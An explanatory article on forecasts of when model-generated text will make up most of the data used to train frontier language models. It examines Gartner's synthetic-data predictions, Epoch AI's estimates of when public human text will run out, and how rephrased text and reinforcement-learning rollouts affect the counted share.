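# Forecasts of when model-generated data will dominate frontier AI training

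## What is being forecast, and how the share is counted

Large language models are computer programs that learn to produce text by training on large amounts of it. Early models learned almost entirely from text that people had written. Since about 2021, analysts, researchers and the heads of AI companies have forecast that model-written text will overtake human text in the training of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given date. The forecast dates range from 2024 to the early 2030s. Whether any of these forecasts has come true depends partly on how the share is counted, because training has several stages and model-written text enters them in different forms.

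The share is counted in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes and generates. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates that a token is around 0.8 of an English word, so a trillion tokens is about 800 billion words.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer collects trillions of tokens, mostly from the web, cleans them, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. Every prediction slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that hold what it has learned. This produces a base model, which is generally not yet suited to practical uses, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). Post-training makes it useful. In fine-tuning, the model learns from a much smaller set of instructions and good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts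 tasks, receives scores for its attempts, and is updated to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For mathematics and programming, the scores can come from a verifier, a program that checks whether the answer is right.

Pretraining text exists before the run begins, and people may have written any share of it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training text during the run, so almost all of that text is model-generated. Much of the disagreement over the share of model-generated data is about whether to count this later stage.

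### Why larger runs need more text

A standard approximation for pretraining compute is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the total number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. A developer with a fixed compute budget must therefore choose between a larger model and more training tokens.

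Until 2022 most developers used additional compute to train larger models rather than to train on more text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models of different sizes and found that a model with twice as many parameters should be trained on twice as many tokens. They tested this with Chinchilla, which used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much training text. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a large range of tasks. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the rule of thumb for compute-optimal training, which divides a given amount of compute between model size and training text so as to minimize prediction error.

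Putting D = 20N into the formula for training compute gives D = √(20C/6), so a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as much text. This is the basic reason the amount of text used in training has grown with compute. In the 2024 revision of their paper, Villalobos and colleagues measured the growth in text at about 2.4 times a year.

Many developers train on well over 20 tokens per parameter. Overtraining means using more tokens than is optimal for the training budget to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. This often saves money overall, because training is paid for once while running costs grow with use. The smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. Models nearer the frontier tend to have less extreme ratios, since overtraining a very large model is very expensive. But even a fivefold increase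 in the ratio, at fixed compute, multiplies the text required by √5, or about 2.2.

A developer who is short of text can also train on the same text more than once. Each complete pass through a dataset is an epoch. Repeated tokens still count towards D in the cost formula, but they improve the model less than fresh ones. Tramel (2026), a researcher at Nvidia, said in the Berkeley lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* that repetition starts to hurt at about four epochs for ordinary models and about two for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. Tramel added that all modern frontier models are mixture-of-experts models. If so, repetition stretches the supply of human text only modestly, and beyond that a developer must find new text or generate it.

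### What models write for training

A rephrased document is the simplest kind of model-generated data to make. A model rewrites an existing page in another form while keeping the content. In Tramel's example, the model rewords a sentence stating that California generated about 285 terawatt-hours in 2019, nearly a fifth of it from solar, but keeps the year, quantity and proportion.

In generation from scratch, a model writes from a prompt alone, with no source document. A developer might ask for a beginner's chapter on magnetism with exercises, then request a million other chapters the same way. Microsoft trained Phi-1, a small model from 2023, partly on about 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises generated in a similar way, along with a larger amount of filtered web text.

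Checked solutions to problems are another kind of model-generated data. For example, a model translates a short Python function into C++, and the developer runs the translation and keeps it only if it works. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024), which covers a later model in the same series, describes running generated code against tests. Where collected questions lacked accurate answers, the developers had a model answer several times and used the majority answer. This is a weaker check because a model can make the same mistake repeatedly.

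Rollouts are the attempts that a model writes during reinforcement learning. If it tries twenty times to repair a faulty program and three of the repairs pass the tests, the update makes the model more likely to do what those three did. Developers can keep checked solutions for years and train any number of models on them, but rollouts usually come from the model being trained, at its current level of skill, and become less useful as it improves.

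Rephrased text is hard to classify. A model writes every token of it, and researchers normally label it synthetic. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), for instance, calls FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens made by rewriting web pages, synthetic. But a person supplied the facts and chose the subject. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes rephrasing as preserving the meaning while polishing the wording, including by deleting junk that web scraping leaves in the middle of sentences. Rephrasing also cannot cover a subject nobody has written about, so it depends on human-written text even though it is meant to ease the shortage of it.

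There is some evidence that rewritten web pages keep much, though not all, of the original human content. Abdin and colleagues trained two experimental models without direct web text and compared them with an earlier Phi model on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. The one trained only on generated data other than rewrites scored 14.8 points below the Phi model. The one trained on half generated data and half rewritten web pages scored 7.7 points below it.

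The generated share of a training set can depend heavily on whether rephrased text counts as generated or human. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes Trinity Large, an open model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens from a pool of 20 trillion. More than 8 trillion tokens of data were generated for the model, including about 6.5 trillion of rephrased web pages, 1 trillion of multilingual text made in a similar way, and some 800 billion of reworked code files. If all of this went into the pool, around 40% of the pool was generated. Counting rephrased text as human would put the share near zero.

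The boundary between rephrased and newly generated text is also unclear. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Feiyang Kang and colleagues count both Wikipedia-style rewrites and question-and-answer versions of a page as rephrasing, and treat textbook-style data as a separate category. But the 50 types of data that the Phi-4 developers call synthetic all began from seeds, many of them excerpts from web pages, books and code, which a model then turned into exercises or discussions. An exercise based on a human paragraph has a human source and partly new content, so it could reasonably be counted as either rephrased or newly generated.

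### Three forecasts that people quote as one

A forecast of share concerns how much of the training data will be model-generated by some date. The analyst firm Gartner, for example, predicted that synthetic data would make up most of it by 2024. A forecast of exhaustion concerns when developers will have used up the available human-written text, which Villalobos and colleagues place between 2026 and 2032. A third claim, about progress, is that models will stop improving unless generated data makes up for the shortage of human text. Newspaper accounts of "running out of data" tend to conflate the three.

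Any of them can be true while the others are false. The generated share can pass one half (the crossover) while plenty of human text remains, if developers find generated text cheaper or more useful. Something like this happened on a small scale with the Phi models. Abdin and colleagues had fresh web text available, but found that further passes over their generated data did more to raise scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. Human text could also run out while the generated share stayed low, if developers turned to private data, to images and video, or to methods that learn more from each token. Villalobos and colleagues discuss all of these routes and say that running out of human text need not hold back further scaling.

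Researchers have debated the claim about progress separately. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 that pretraining as people knew it would end, because "we have but one internet." Eleven months later Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said the improvement from Gemini 2.5 to 3.0 was as big as any the team had seen, with "No walls in sight!" His report is evidence against an early stall, but it doesn't show what share of the training data was model-generated, since a model can improve by training on human text, generated text or any mixture.

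### One run, several shares

Even a forecast of share alone needs a denominator, as the published pretraining mixture for Phi-4 shows. Counting repeats, 40% of the training tokens were what its developers called synthetic and another 15% were rewritten web pages, so generated data exceeded half only if the rewrites are included. The two categories together made up just 18% of unique tokens, about 580 billion out of some 3.3 trillion, because training passed over the synthetic part nearly 14 times and the filtered web only slightly more than once. A further 20% of the training tokens, counting repeats, were code, a mix of human and generated files in proportions that the developers do not give.

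In a hypothetical example that includes training after pretraining, a model first reads 30 trillion tokens in pretraining, 6 trillion of them model-generated. It then learns from 10 trillion rollout tokens in a reinforcement-learning stage that uses as much compute as pretraining. Each stage counts as one unit of compute, and the pretraining unit is spread evenly over its tokens.

| Measure (invented run) | Whole run | Generated part | Generated share |
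|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining tokens | 30 trillion | 6 trillion | 20% |
| All training tokens | 40 trillion | 16 trillion | 40% |
| Training compute | 2 units | 1.2 units | 60% |

Ten trillion rollout tokens could take as much chip time as 30 trillion pretraining tokens, partly because rollouts have to be generated before a model can train on them. In Tramel's formula, training takes 6 operations per parameter for each token and generation takes 2, so a rollout token takes 8. That gives 80 trillion operations per parameter for the rollouts and 180 trillion for pretraining. Lower chip efficiency can close most of that gap. The research group Epoch AI assumes that developers get 15–35% of a chip's peak speed in pretraining and only 5–20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of those ranges, each rollout operation takes twice as much chip time, so the rollouts take as long as 160 trillion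 pretraining operations per parameter. Any rollouts that the developer generates and discards add to that. The 60% is therefore roughly right for chip time, while the same token counts would give about 45% if measured in operations.

The equal split between stages is within the range developers have reported, but real cases vary widely. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) measured one full development pipeline and found that reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million chip-hours, or 17% of the total, excluding data generated in advance. If reinforcement learning took 17% of the invented run's compute instead of half, and the rest were treated like its pretraining, the generated share of compute would fall from 60% to about a third. At the other end of the range, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips, but gives no token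 counts. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* puts 85% of that coding model's compute into additional training and reinforcement learning on top of an open base model, Kimi K2.5. The 85% is not a generated share, because Cursor does not separate the two and additional training can include human text.

A forecast that generated data will make up more than half of frontier training by the year of the invented run would be wrong under either token count but right if the share is measured by chip time. A forecast can therefore be scored only if it specifies the measure and whether rephrased text counts as generated data.

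## The analysts' forecast: mostly synthetic by 2024, and far more by 2030

Analysts at Gartner, an American firm that sells research and advice to businesses, predicted that synthetic data would make up 60% of the data used in AI and analytics projects by 2024, and would "completely overshadow" real data in AI models by 2030. Among forecasts of synthetic data's share, Gartner's had the earliest deadline. The analysts were mostly talking about the simulations, customer tables and images that businesses make when they lack enough real examples, though journalists and researchers have often quoted both predictions as being about large language models.

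### The first versions

The 60% figure goes back at least to 24 July 2021, when Andrew White of Gartner published a blog post whose web address contains the full prediction. IEEE Spectrum's *Are You Still Using Real Data to Train Your AI?* (2022), an interview with an Nvidia executive about simulation, links to the post. The post was about data for "AI and analytics projects", which include much ordinary business computing.

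Gartner's other predictions about synthetic data at the time suggest that the firm was thinking of banks, hospitals and retailers, which hold sensitive records and have trouble sharing them. Aetion's *Predictions and resolutions for synthetic data* (2021) lists several of these predictions. By 2024, synthetic data would halve the amount of real data that machine learning needed. By 2025, it would let companies collect less personal data from customers and avoid 70% of sanctions for privacy violations.

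In an August 2023 press release, Gartner (2023) gave the starting point of 1% in 2021 and repeated the 60% prediction in a list of data-science trends. The release gives no source for the 1%, no method for the 60% and no unit for either. The unit matters when "data" includes tables, pictures and video. An hour of simulated driving footage can take up more storage than a million rows of real customer records, so a company that uses both could have data that is almost entirely synthetic by bytes but hardly synthetic by number of records.

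The forecast also implied very fast growth. For synthetic data to rise from 1% to 60%, its ratio to real data would have had to go from 1:99 to 3:2. That is about a 150-fold increase in three years, or more than fivefold a year.

Sumit Agarwal, a senior analyst at Gartner, was more cautious about the technology. In December 2021, five months after White's post, Vanian (2021) reported in *Why synthetic data is such a hot topic* that Agarwal thought synthetic-data startups needed several more years to improve their products and show that they worked outside a few test cases. The electricity company Duke Energy told Vanian's magazine, Fortune, that its experiments with synthetic data had produced AI systems that weren't very good.

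### Linden's argument

Gartner made its public case for the 2030 prediction in *Is Synthetic Data the Future of AI?* (2022), an interview with Alexander Linden, one of its vice presidents. Linden defined synthetic data as data generated artificially rather than observed directly in the real world. Language models can generate such data, but so can simulators, statistical models and simple rules.

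Linden conceded that real data is almost always the best source of insight. But it is often expensive or unbalanced, and privacy law can prevent a company from using, sharing or moving it. It also lacks possible events that have not happened yet, and may include too few examples of rare ones for a model to learn from. A bank may have millions of legitimate transactions and only a few cases of some new kind of fraud. If it simulates a market full of customers and fraudsters, it can produce as many cases as it likes, each already labelled, because the bank knows which of its simulated customers are criminals. Linden's examples included this sort of simulation, cashierless shops and data for product demonstrations.

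Linden thinks synthetic data could be worth more than direct observation, because experts can build their knowledge into the process that makes it. But its quality depends on the model that generates it, so users have to check results against human-labelled real data. Synthetic data may still leak private information.

This is a good argument that many businesses would find synthetic data useful, but a much weaker one that it would overshadow real data everywhere, and it gives no basis for a date. Linden did not say how Gartner arrived at 2030, though the firm's analysts may have explained their reasoning in a further report that the interview refers clients to.

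The argument also fitted language models rather badly in 2022, because their developers could collect plenty of text from the web at low cost, and it needed no labels. Linden's reasons did fit companies like those in Vanian's article. The tractor maker John Deere lacked photographs of weeds in every kind of light, so it made synthetic ones. Quadridox, which makes X-ray technology, improved its baggage screening with fake scans of bags containing weapons. A company in that position might have real scans of only five different knives, but a generator can vary them without limit.

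Gartner's analysts did mention synthetic text for training chatbots in *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2023* (Jaffri, 2023), part of an annual series on how far technologies have matured. *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2024* (2024), published six months before the deadline for the 60% prediction, added that growing use of generative AI would create demand for synthetic data in pretraining.

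### How the wording changed

In March 2022, INFORMS (2022), a society for operations research, still quoted the 60% prediction as one about "AI and analytics projects". A month later, Tech Brew (2022) reported it as 60% of all AI training data. Gartner loosened its own wording to "data for AI" in an August 2023 press release. Tech Monitor covered that release the same week and changed the phrase to "all AI model training data".

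Ordinary companies run most of the projects, so a claim about projects is mostly about them. A claim about all training data is mostly about whoever trains on the most data, which for text means a handful of AI laboratories. Thousands of firms could therefore switch to synthetic customer tables without noticeably changing the synthetic share of all training data.

The 2030 prediction also has a weaker version. In September 2022 a Gartner analyst wrote in AI Business' *Gartner* (2022) that synthetic data would overshadow real data "in a wide range of AI models". This wording omits "completely" and allows for exceptions. The consultancy Accenture worded the prediction as "most of the data in AI models", which would be true at 51%. By February 2024 SiliconANGLE (2024) was linking the prediction to the growth of large language models after ChatGPT's launch.

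Researchers gave the numbers more authority by citing them. *Deep Aramaic* (2023), a paper on teaching computers to read ancient inscriptions, includes a chart of synthetic data growth that follows Gartner's prediction, and a reader could easily mistake the curve for a measurement. *Insights from Publishing Open Data in Industry-Academia Collaboration* (2025) cites the move from 1% to 60% as under way. In September 2025, nine months after 2024 ended, AI Magazine (2025) still used the present tense "predicts" for Gartner's 2024 forecast.

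Gartner predicted that 75% of businesses would use generative AI to create synthetic customer data by 2026, up from less than 5% in 2023. The software company SAS quotes this prediction in *Why Synthetic Data Is Essential for Your Organization's AI-Driven Future* (2024), citing a Gartner report of 28 February 2024. Dataversity's *When Real Data Runs Dry* misreports it as a prediction that 75% of the data in AI projects will be synthetic by 2026. Gartner's figure is a percentage of businesses, and a business counts however little synthetic data it makes. If 75 out of 100 equally large businesses each generated 2% of their data, the prediction would be correct, but only 1.5% of the 100 businesses' data would be synthetic.

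The 75% forecast has also since been reported as a result. AI Magicx's *Synthetic Data Is Eating AI Training* says a 2026 Gartner report "confirmed" that 75% of enterprises now use synthetic data to train AI. The number matches the 2024 forecast, so the website has probably mistaken a prediction for a finding, and its claim is poor evidence that the prediction came true.

Market forecasts often appear next to Gartner's numbers and seem to support them. Tech Brew, for example, set the 60% prediction beside an estimate from the research firm Cognilytica that the synthetic-data market would grow from $110 million in 2021 to $1.15 billion in 2027. At that rate, about 48% a year, the market would be a little over three times as large by 2024. Gartner's prediction required synthetic data to grow roughly 150-fold relative to real data over the same period. Both could be right if prices collapsed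 or if companies made most of their synthetic data themselves, as John Deere did. But revenue would then be a very poor measure of synthetic data's share, and an even worse one for AI laboratories, which can generate training text with their own models instead of buying it.

### Did the 2024 prediction come true?

Gartner's public statements from the target year onward don't include a measurement of the share, so nobody can score the prediction exactly. The firm did publish estimates of a related figure, the proportion of potential users who had adopted synthetic data. In July 2023 its analysts put this at 1% to 5%, according to Jaffri's report. Gartner publicly repeated the 60% prediction 13 days later. In June 2024 its analysts estimated adoption at 5% to 20% and expected synthetic data to become mainstream in two to five years.

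The share of organizations that had adopted synthetic data limits what the synthetic share of all data could plausibly have been. Suppose that 20% of organizations had adopted it and that all organizations used equal amounts of data. The synthetic share would then be only 20%, even if the adopters used no real data. To reach 60%, each adopter would have to use six times as much data as each of the others, and all of it would have to be synthetic. The first condition isn't absurd, since some organizations use much more data than others. A company that trains self-driving cars in simulated cities may well use far more than six times as much as an insurer. The second condition is much harder to believe, since Gartner's analysts themselves advised combining synthetic with real data.

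Other Gartner statements are also hard to reconcile with the prediction that most data for AI and analytics would be synthetic by 2024. In *Safeguarding Privacy with Synthetic Data*, an interview from June 2024, the analyst Alys Woodward discussed obstacles to widespread adoption. Many people assumed that synthetic data must be inferior because it wasn't real. Tables also posed a technical difficulty. The more faithfully a synthetic table reproduces the original, the easier it becomes to match an unusual record to a real person, and adding random noise to prevent this makes the table less useful. An undated Gartner report on insurance, *Emerging Tech Impact Radar*, puts synthetic tables three to six years away from even early adoption in that industry. The prediction was very probably wrong, and by a wide margin.

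The forecast was probably wrong about frontier language models too, though there is less evidence. Leading laboratories did not publish the share of their training data that was synthetic. *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025) notes that OpenAI, Google, Meta and others had reported using synthetic data or advertised their models' ability to make it, which shows that the practice was common but not how large the share was. The best comparison is Phi-4, a model from the end of 2024 whose developers relied unusually heavily on generated text. The known generated share of its pretraining mixture was more than half only if rewritten web pages are counted. For the 60% prediction to hold in pretraining, frontier developers would have had to use about as large a share as Phi-4's developers did, or a larger one.

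### Gartner since 2024, and how to judge 2030

Gartner's more recent predictions are mostly about what can go wrong. In June 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2027, 60% of data and analytics leaders would face "critical failures in managing synthetic data". It warned that such data may not represent real situations accurately, grow fast enough to meet demand or fit into existing systems. It recommended better metadata, meaning records of where each dataset came from and how it was made. Gartner did not define a critical failure, so this prediction will also be hard to score. It does imply wide adoption, since only companies that have synthetic data can fail to manage it. The 60% is a share of leaders and is unrelated to the forecast that 60% of data would be synthetic by 2024.

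In January 2026 Gartner (2026) addressed AI-generated text that developers train on unintentionally. Some of the web pages and other sources used to train language models already contain such text, and Gartner expected that nearly all of them eventually would if current trends continued. It warned of model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models produce text that no longer reflects reality. It also predicted that by 2028 half of organizations would adopt "zero-trust" data governance, which means no longer assuming that a person wrote a given piece of data. Gartner did not repeat the prediction for 2030 in this announcement or the one from June 2025, but others have continued to repeat it.

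That prediction has about four years left, and Gartner never put a number on "completely overshadow". The phrase should mean well over 60%, because Gartner expected 60% by 2024. A 90% synthetic share would clearly satisfy it, but a bare majority would not. Gartner's original claim was about AI in general, so a fair test would be a survey or audit of data across many industries that counts tables, images and text separately. The prediction would succeed if synthetic data made up a large majority in most of these categories, and fail if real data still made up half or more in most of them. The softer version, about "a wide range" of models, is almost certain to come true, because a few fields that depend on simulation could be enough to satisfy it.

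The prediction needs a separate test for frontier language models. It would clearly succeed if several leading developers disclosed that generated text made up around 90% of their pretraining tokens even with rephrased pages counted as human, and clearly fail if human text was still the majority with rephrased pages counted as generated. Many outcomes lie in between, such as generated data dominating only because of reinforcement learning rollouts. Chatbot-written web pages that developers collect by accident would complicate the count further, because they are artificial by Linden's definition but a developer that cannot recognize them will report them as human.

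Scoring the forecast would also require disclosures that developers have not so far had to make. *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data* quotes a November 2024 draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which recommended that developers document how they generate training data and which models they use. A developer could follow that recommendation in full without disclosing what share of its training data was generated.

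## The exhaustion forecast: when training will have used all public human text

Unlike Gartner, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI published the method behind their dates, so anyone can change an assumption and see how far the date moves. They estimated how much public human text exists and how fast training datasets are growing, then calculated when the largest dataset would be as big as the whole usable supply. The median estimate in the 2024 revision of their paper is 2028, with an 80% chance that it happens between 2026 and 2032. They did not forecast when generated data would dominate training, but adding one more assumption to their model would give such a date.

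### The supply

The estimate starts with the indexed web, the pages that search engines list. The researchers estimated its size by measuring how common each of 100 words is in a large sample of web pages, then looking up how many results Google reports for each word. For example, if a word appeared on 1% of the sampled pages and had 2.5 billion Google results, the index would hold about 250 billion pages. Their actual median estimate was also 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. They estimated that the indexed web contains 510 trillion tokens of text, or about 2,000 tokens a page.

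This is a rough way to measure the web. The researchers queried Google through a software interface, and the ordinary search page would have given roughly half the total. The true total could also be up to 2.25 times as large if English makes up only 20% of the web, as another survey estimated, rather than the roughly 45% of pages it makes up in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

Villalobos and colleagues assume that 10% to 40% of this text is worth training on. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, a follow-up from later in 2024, reports that the filtering for FineWeb, a public dataset of web pages, kept about 15% of the tokens.

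The last step accounts for training on the same text more than once, which multiplies the supply by two to five. The result is the effective stock, which is the usable human text counted with the repeat readings that still help. The low ends of the ranges give 510 trillion × 0.1 × 2, or about 100 trillion tokens, and the high ends give 510 trillion × 0.4 × 5, or about 1,000 trillion. Epoch AI reports the same two numbers as its 90% interval in a summary of the revised paper, with a central estimate of 300 trillion. That is roughly what 20% usable text and a multiplier of three would give.

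New writing does not seem to add much to the stock of public text. Google's index has fluctuated around the same average size for a decade, even though more people go online every year. Dead links may cancel out new pages, since most studies find that 2% to 16% of links break each year. Google may also be capping its index, or the available measurements may miss growth outside the West.

### What a repeat reading is worth

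The allowance for repeats is based on experiments by Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained about 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, on datasets repeated different numbers of times. They trained one of the larger models on four passes through 44 billion tokens. Its prediction error on unseen text was only 0.5% higher than that of a same-sized model trained on a single pass through 178 billion different tokens.

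They fitted a formula to the results:

D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of readings after the first, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. R\*, estimated at about 15, sets how quickly repeats lose their value. By this formula, reading a text four times is as useful as reading 3.7 times as much fresh text once, and reading it sixteen times is as useful as reading 10.5 times as much. No number of readings can raise this above 16 times. Epoch AI's multiplier of two to five is therefore fairly cautious.

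Newer measurements assign less value to repeated text but support the same range. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that a token in a second reading is worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average repeated token falls to half the value of a fresh one after about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 readings, where D/N is the number of training tokens per parameter. At the compute-optimal ratio of 20, that is about five and a half readings, which makes the text worth 3.3 times its length in fresh tokens. Unlike Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, their results also allow for repetition to do harm. With a fixed supply of text, loss eventually rises again as compute grows, however the developer divides the extra compute between a larger model and more readings.

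These experiments used models far smaller than frontier ones. If Tramel is right that repetition starts to hurt mixture-of-experts models after about two passes through the data, the multiplier for frontier training is near the bottom of Epoch AI's range. The effective stock would then be about 200 trillion tokens, and developers would use it up about half a year sooner.

### The demand

Villalobos and colleagues combine two projections of demand. One extends the historical trend, in which the largest datasets held about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in ln(30)/ln(2.4), or about 3.9, years. Counting from 2024, that is around the start of 2028.

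The other projection starts from compute. Epoch AI expected the largest training runs to reach 5 × 10^28 operations in 2028. For a run of that size, the compute-optimal formula, D = √(20C/6), gives about 400 trillion tokens. A run that needed exactly 300 trillion would take 2.7 × 10^28 operations. If compute grows fourfold a year, as Epoch AI assumes, the largest runs would go from the smaller size to the larger in only about five months.

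The two projections give the same exhaustion date but different rates of dataset growth. If compute grows fourfold each year, the formula justifies only a doubling of text, because the optimal dataset size grows with the square root of compute. Datasets had been growing faster than that, probably in part because developers were moving from too few tokens per parameter to 20 and then well beyond.

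Epoch AI's own estimates of the trend also differ. Its 2025 report *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, gives recent growth as 2.7-fold a year, while its page tracking dataset sizes gives 3.7-fold for language models. The table applies the same calculation to different stocks and growth rates.

| Effective stock (tokens) | Yearly growth in datasets | Years from 10 trillion tokens to exhaustion |
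|---|---|---|
| 300 trillion | 2.4-fold | 3.9 |
| 100 trillion | 2.4-fold | 2.6 |
| 1,000 trillion | 2.4-fold | 5.3 |
| 300 trillion | 2-fold | 4.9 |
| 300 trillion | 2.7-fold | 3.4 |
| 300 trillion | 3.7-fold | 2.6 |

If datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, a tenfold difference in the stock of text moves the exhaustion date by less than three years, and halving or doubling the stock moves it by less than ten months. Most errors in counting the web are therefore tolerable. The growth rate is a bigger concern, because the forecast assumes it will hold for years and developers can change it at any time. A stock of 300 trillion tokens would last until 2032 if datasets grew only about 1.5-fold a year from 2024.

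### Overtraining brings the date forward

The compute projection assumes compute-optimal training, but many developers overtrain their models to make them cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues built a simple model of a developer's profits to see how far this might go. The developer chooses the number of parameters N, the training tokens D and a price P for each token that it sells, so as to maximize

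I(P − 2N) − 6ND

I is the number of tokens sold, 2N is the compute needed to produce each one, and 6ND is the compute needed for training. Training and running the model must also fit within a fixed compute budget. Sales rise as prediction error or price falls.

The most profitable ratio of training tokens to parameters depends heavily on how customers respond to price and quality. When sales respond only weakly to price, the most profitable model is close to compute-optimal. When customers are more sensitive to price, the best ratio is about five times the compute-optimal one. When they care still more about both price and quality, it rises to around 100 times the compute-optimal ratio at 5 × 10^25 operations. These sensitivities are illustrative and were not measured in a real market.

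According to Epoch AI, fivefold overtraining would bring exhaustion forward to 2027, and 100-fold overtraining to 2025. Fivefold overtraining requires 2.2 times as much text. If compute growth doubles the text requirement each year, that would move exhaustion a little over one year earlier. Overtraining 100-fold requires ten times as much text, which would move it 3.3 years earlier.

The 2025 date was never very plausible for the largest models. Meta's Llama 3 70B was trained at about 11 times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, which by the same calculation would move exhaustion to 2026. But Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, was trained on about 16 trillion tokens, or 40 per parameter. That is only twice the compute-optimal ratio and would move exhaustion half a year earlier.

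### What the 2022 version predicted

Later accounts disagree about when the first version of the forecast expected high-quality text to run out. O'Brien's 2024 Associated Press story, *The AI gold rush is hitting a ‘bottleneck’ that could spell disaster*, gives the date as 2026, while Muennighoff and colleagues give 2024. Both years come from the paper, but 2024 was its central prediction.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that high-quality text would run out in mid-2024 if they extended the historical trend, and in early 2024 if they worked from compute (both dates are medians). Both 90% intervals ended in 2025, so they thought the text would almost certainly have run out by 2026. They summarized this in the abstract as exhaustion "likely before 2026", and wrote elsewhere in the paper that it would probably happen between 2023 and 2027. Epoch AI's 2024 summary also gives 2024 as the year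 originally predicted.

The forecast of 2024 looks a little early, even using the paper's own inputs. The largest dataset in October 2022 held about 2 trillion words, and dataset size was doubling every 15.8 months. The researchers estimated the stock of high-quality text at 9 trillion words, which the largest dataset would reach in about August 2025 at that rate.

They separately forecast that low-quality text, which included ordinary social media posts and other unfiltered writing, would run out much later, between 2030 and 2050. The forecast that changed in 2024 was the one for high-quality text.

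The original estimate of the stock was small because of how the researchers defined quality. They looked at the datasets developers were already using, which mixed web pages with books, scientific papers, news and code. They then estimated how many digital books, papers and lines of public code existed. For example, about 170 million papers at 6,000 words each come to about 1 trillion words. They assumed these sources would supply 30% to 50% of a good dataset, so the supply of books, papers and code limited how much web text counted.

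Two findings from 2023 undermined that estimate. Guilherme Penedo and colleagues showed that carefully filtered web text could produce better models than curated collections, so developers no longer needed books and papers in fixed proportions. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate of high-quality text fivefold. Muennighoff and colleagues' work on training on the same text repeatedly then multiplied the effective stock by another two to five. Together these changes raise the original stock of about 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion, which explains much of the increase to the new estimate of 300 trillion.

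Raising the estimated stock of text thirtyfold delayed the forecast by only about four years, partly because the researchers also raised their estimate of demand. They had earlier estimated that datasets doubled every 15.8 months, or grew about 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, datasets would take about six and a half years to grow thirtyfold, compared with 3.9 years at the newer rate of 2.4-fold a year.

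In 2022, the researchers expected high-quality text to run out within two years, but they did not think AI progress was likely to stall. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), a summary of the first version, put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at about 20%, based on a poll of some of Epoch AI's staff.

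### Ways round the limit

In the revision, Villalobos and colleagues expect training based on public human text to become unsustainable within a decade, but they also expect developers to have adopted other data sources by then, and they consider several.

The largest unused supply of human text is private. The researchers estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram hold around a quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion), and that messaging apps hold about as many. Using all of this text would delay exhaustion by only about a year and a half, and would violate users' privacy on a huge scale. No single company has access to all of it, and much of it is probably worse than ordinary web text. The researchers also think paying people to write more is unlikely to be economical.

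Images and video could add about as much data as the web's text. In its follow-up, Epoch AI counts each image or second of video as equivalent to 22 tokens, which adds roughly 400 trillion tokens. But there is little research on how much training on pictures improves a model's language abilities, and the improvement could be much smaller than from the same number of text tokens.

Developers could also train models to learn more from the text they have. The paper cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Nobody knows how much of this comes from using data more efficiently. If much of it does, the improvement might make up for the shortage. The researchers are less hopeful about choosing training data more carefully, because the gains in published experiments have been modest.

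Another option is to keep the dataset at 300 trillion tokens and make the models larger. The researchers calculate that this could improve models by as much as another hundredfold increase in compute-optimal training would, although it would require more compute than that. Progress would continue for another three to six years, more slowly each year, before levelling off. Models might also learn from conversations with users or from experiments in the real world, which the researchers think will eventually be necessary if AI is to go beyond what people already know.

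Epoch AI's view of generated data became more favourable between the two versions. In 2022 it noted that generated data could make the supply almost infinite, but was unsure whether the data would be useful or affordable. In 2024 it named generated data as one of the most promising solutions, along with learning from other kinds of data, but cautioned that generated data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and programming. It was optimistic mainly because developers were spending far more on compute than on data, and a shortage would give them a strong incentive to shift money towards solving the problem. That incentive is a good reason to expect a lot of effort, but weaker evidence that the effort will succeed.

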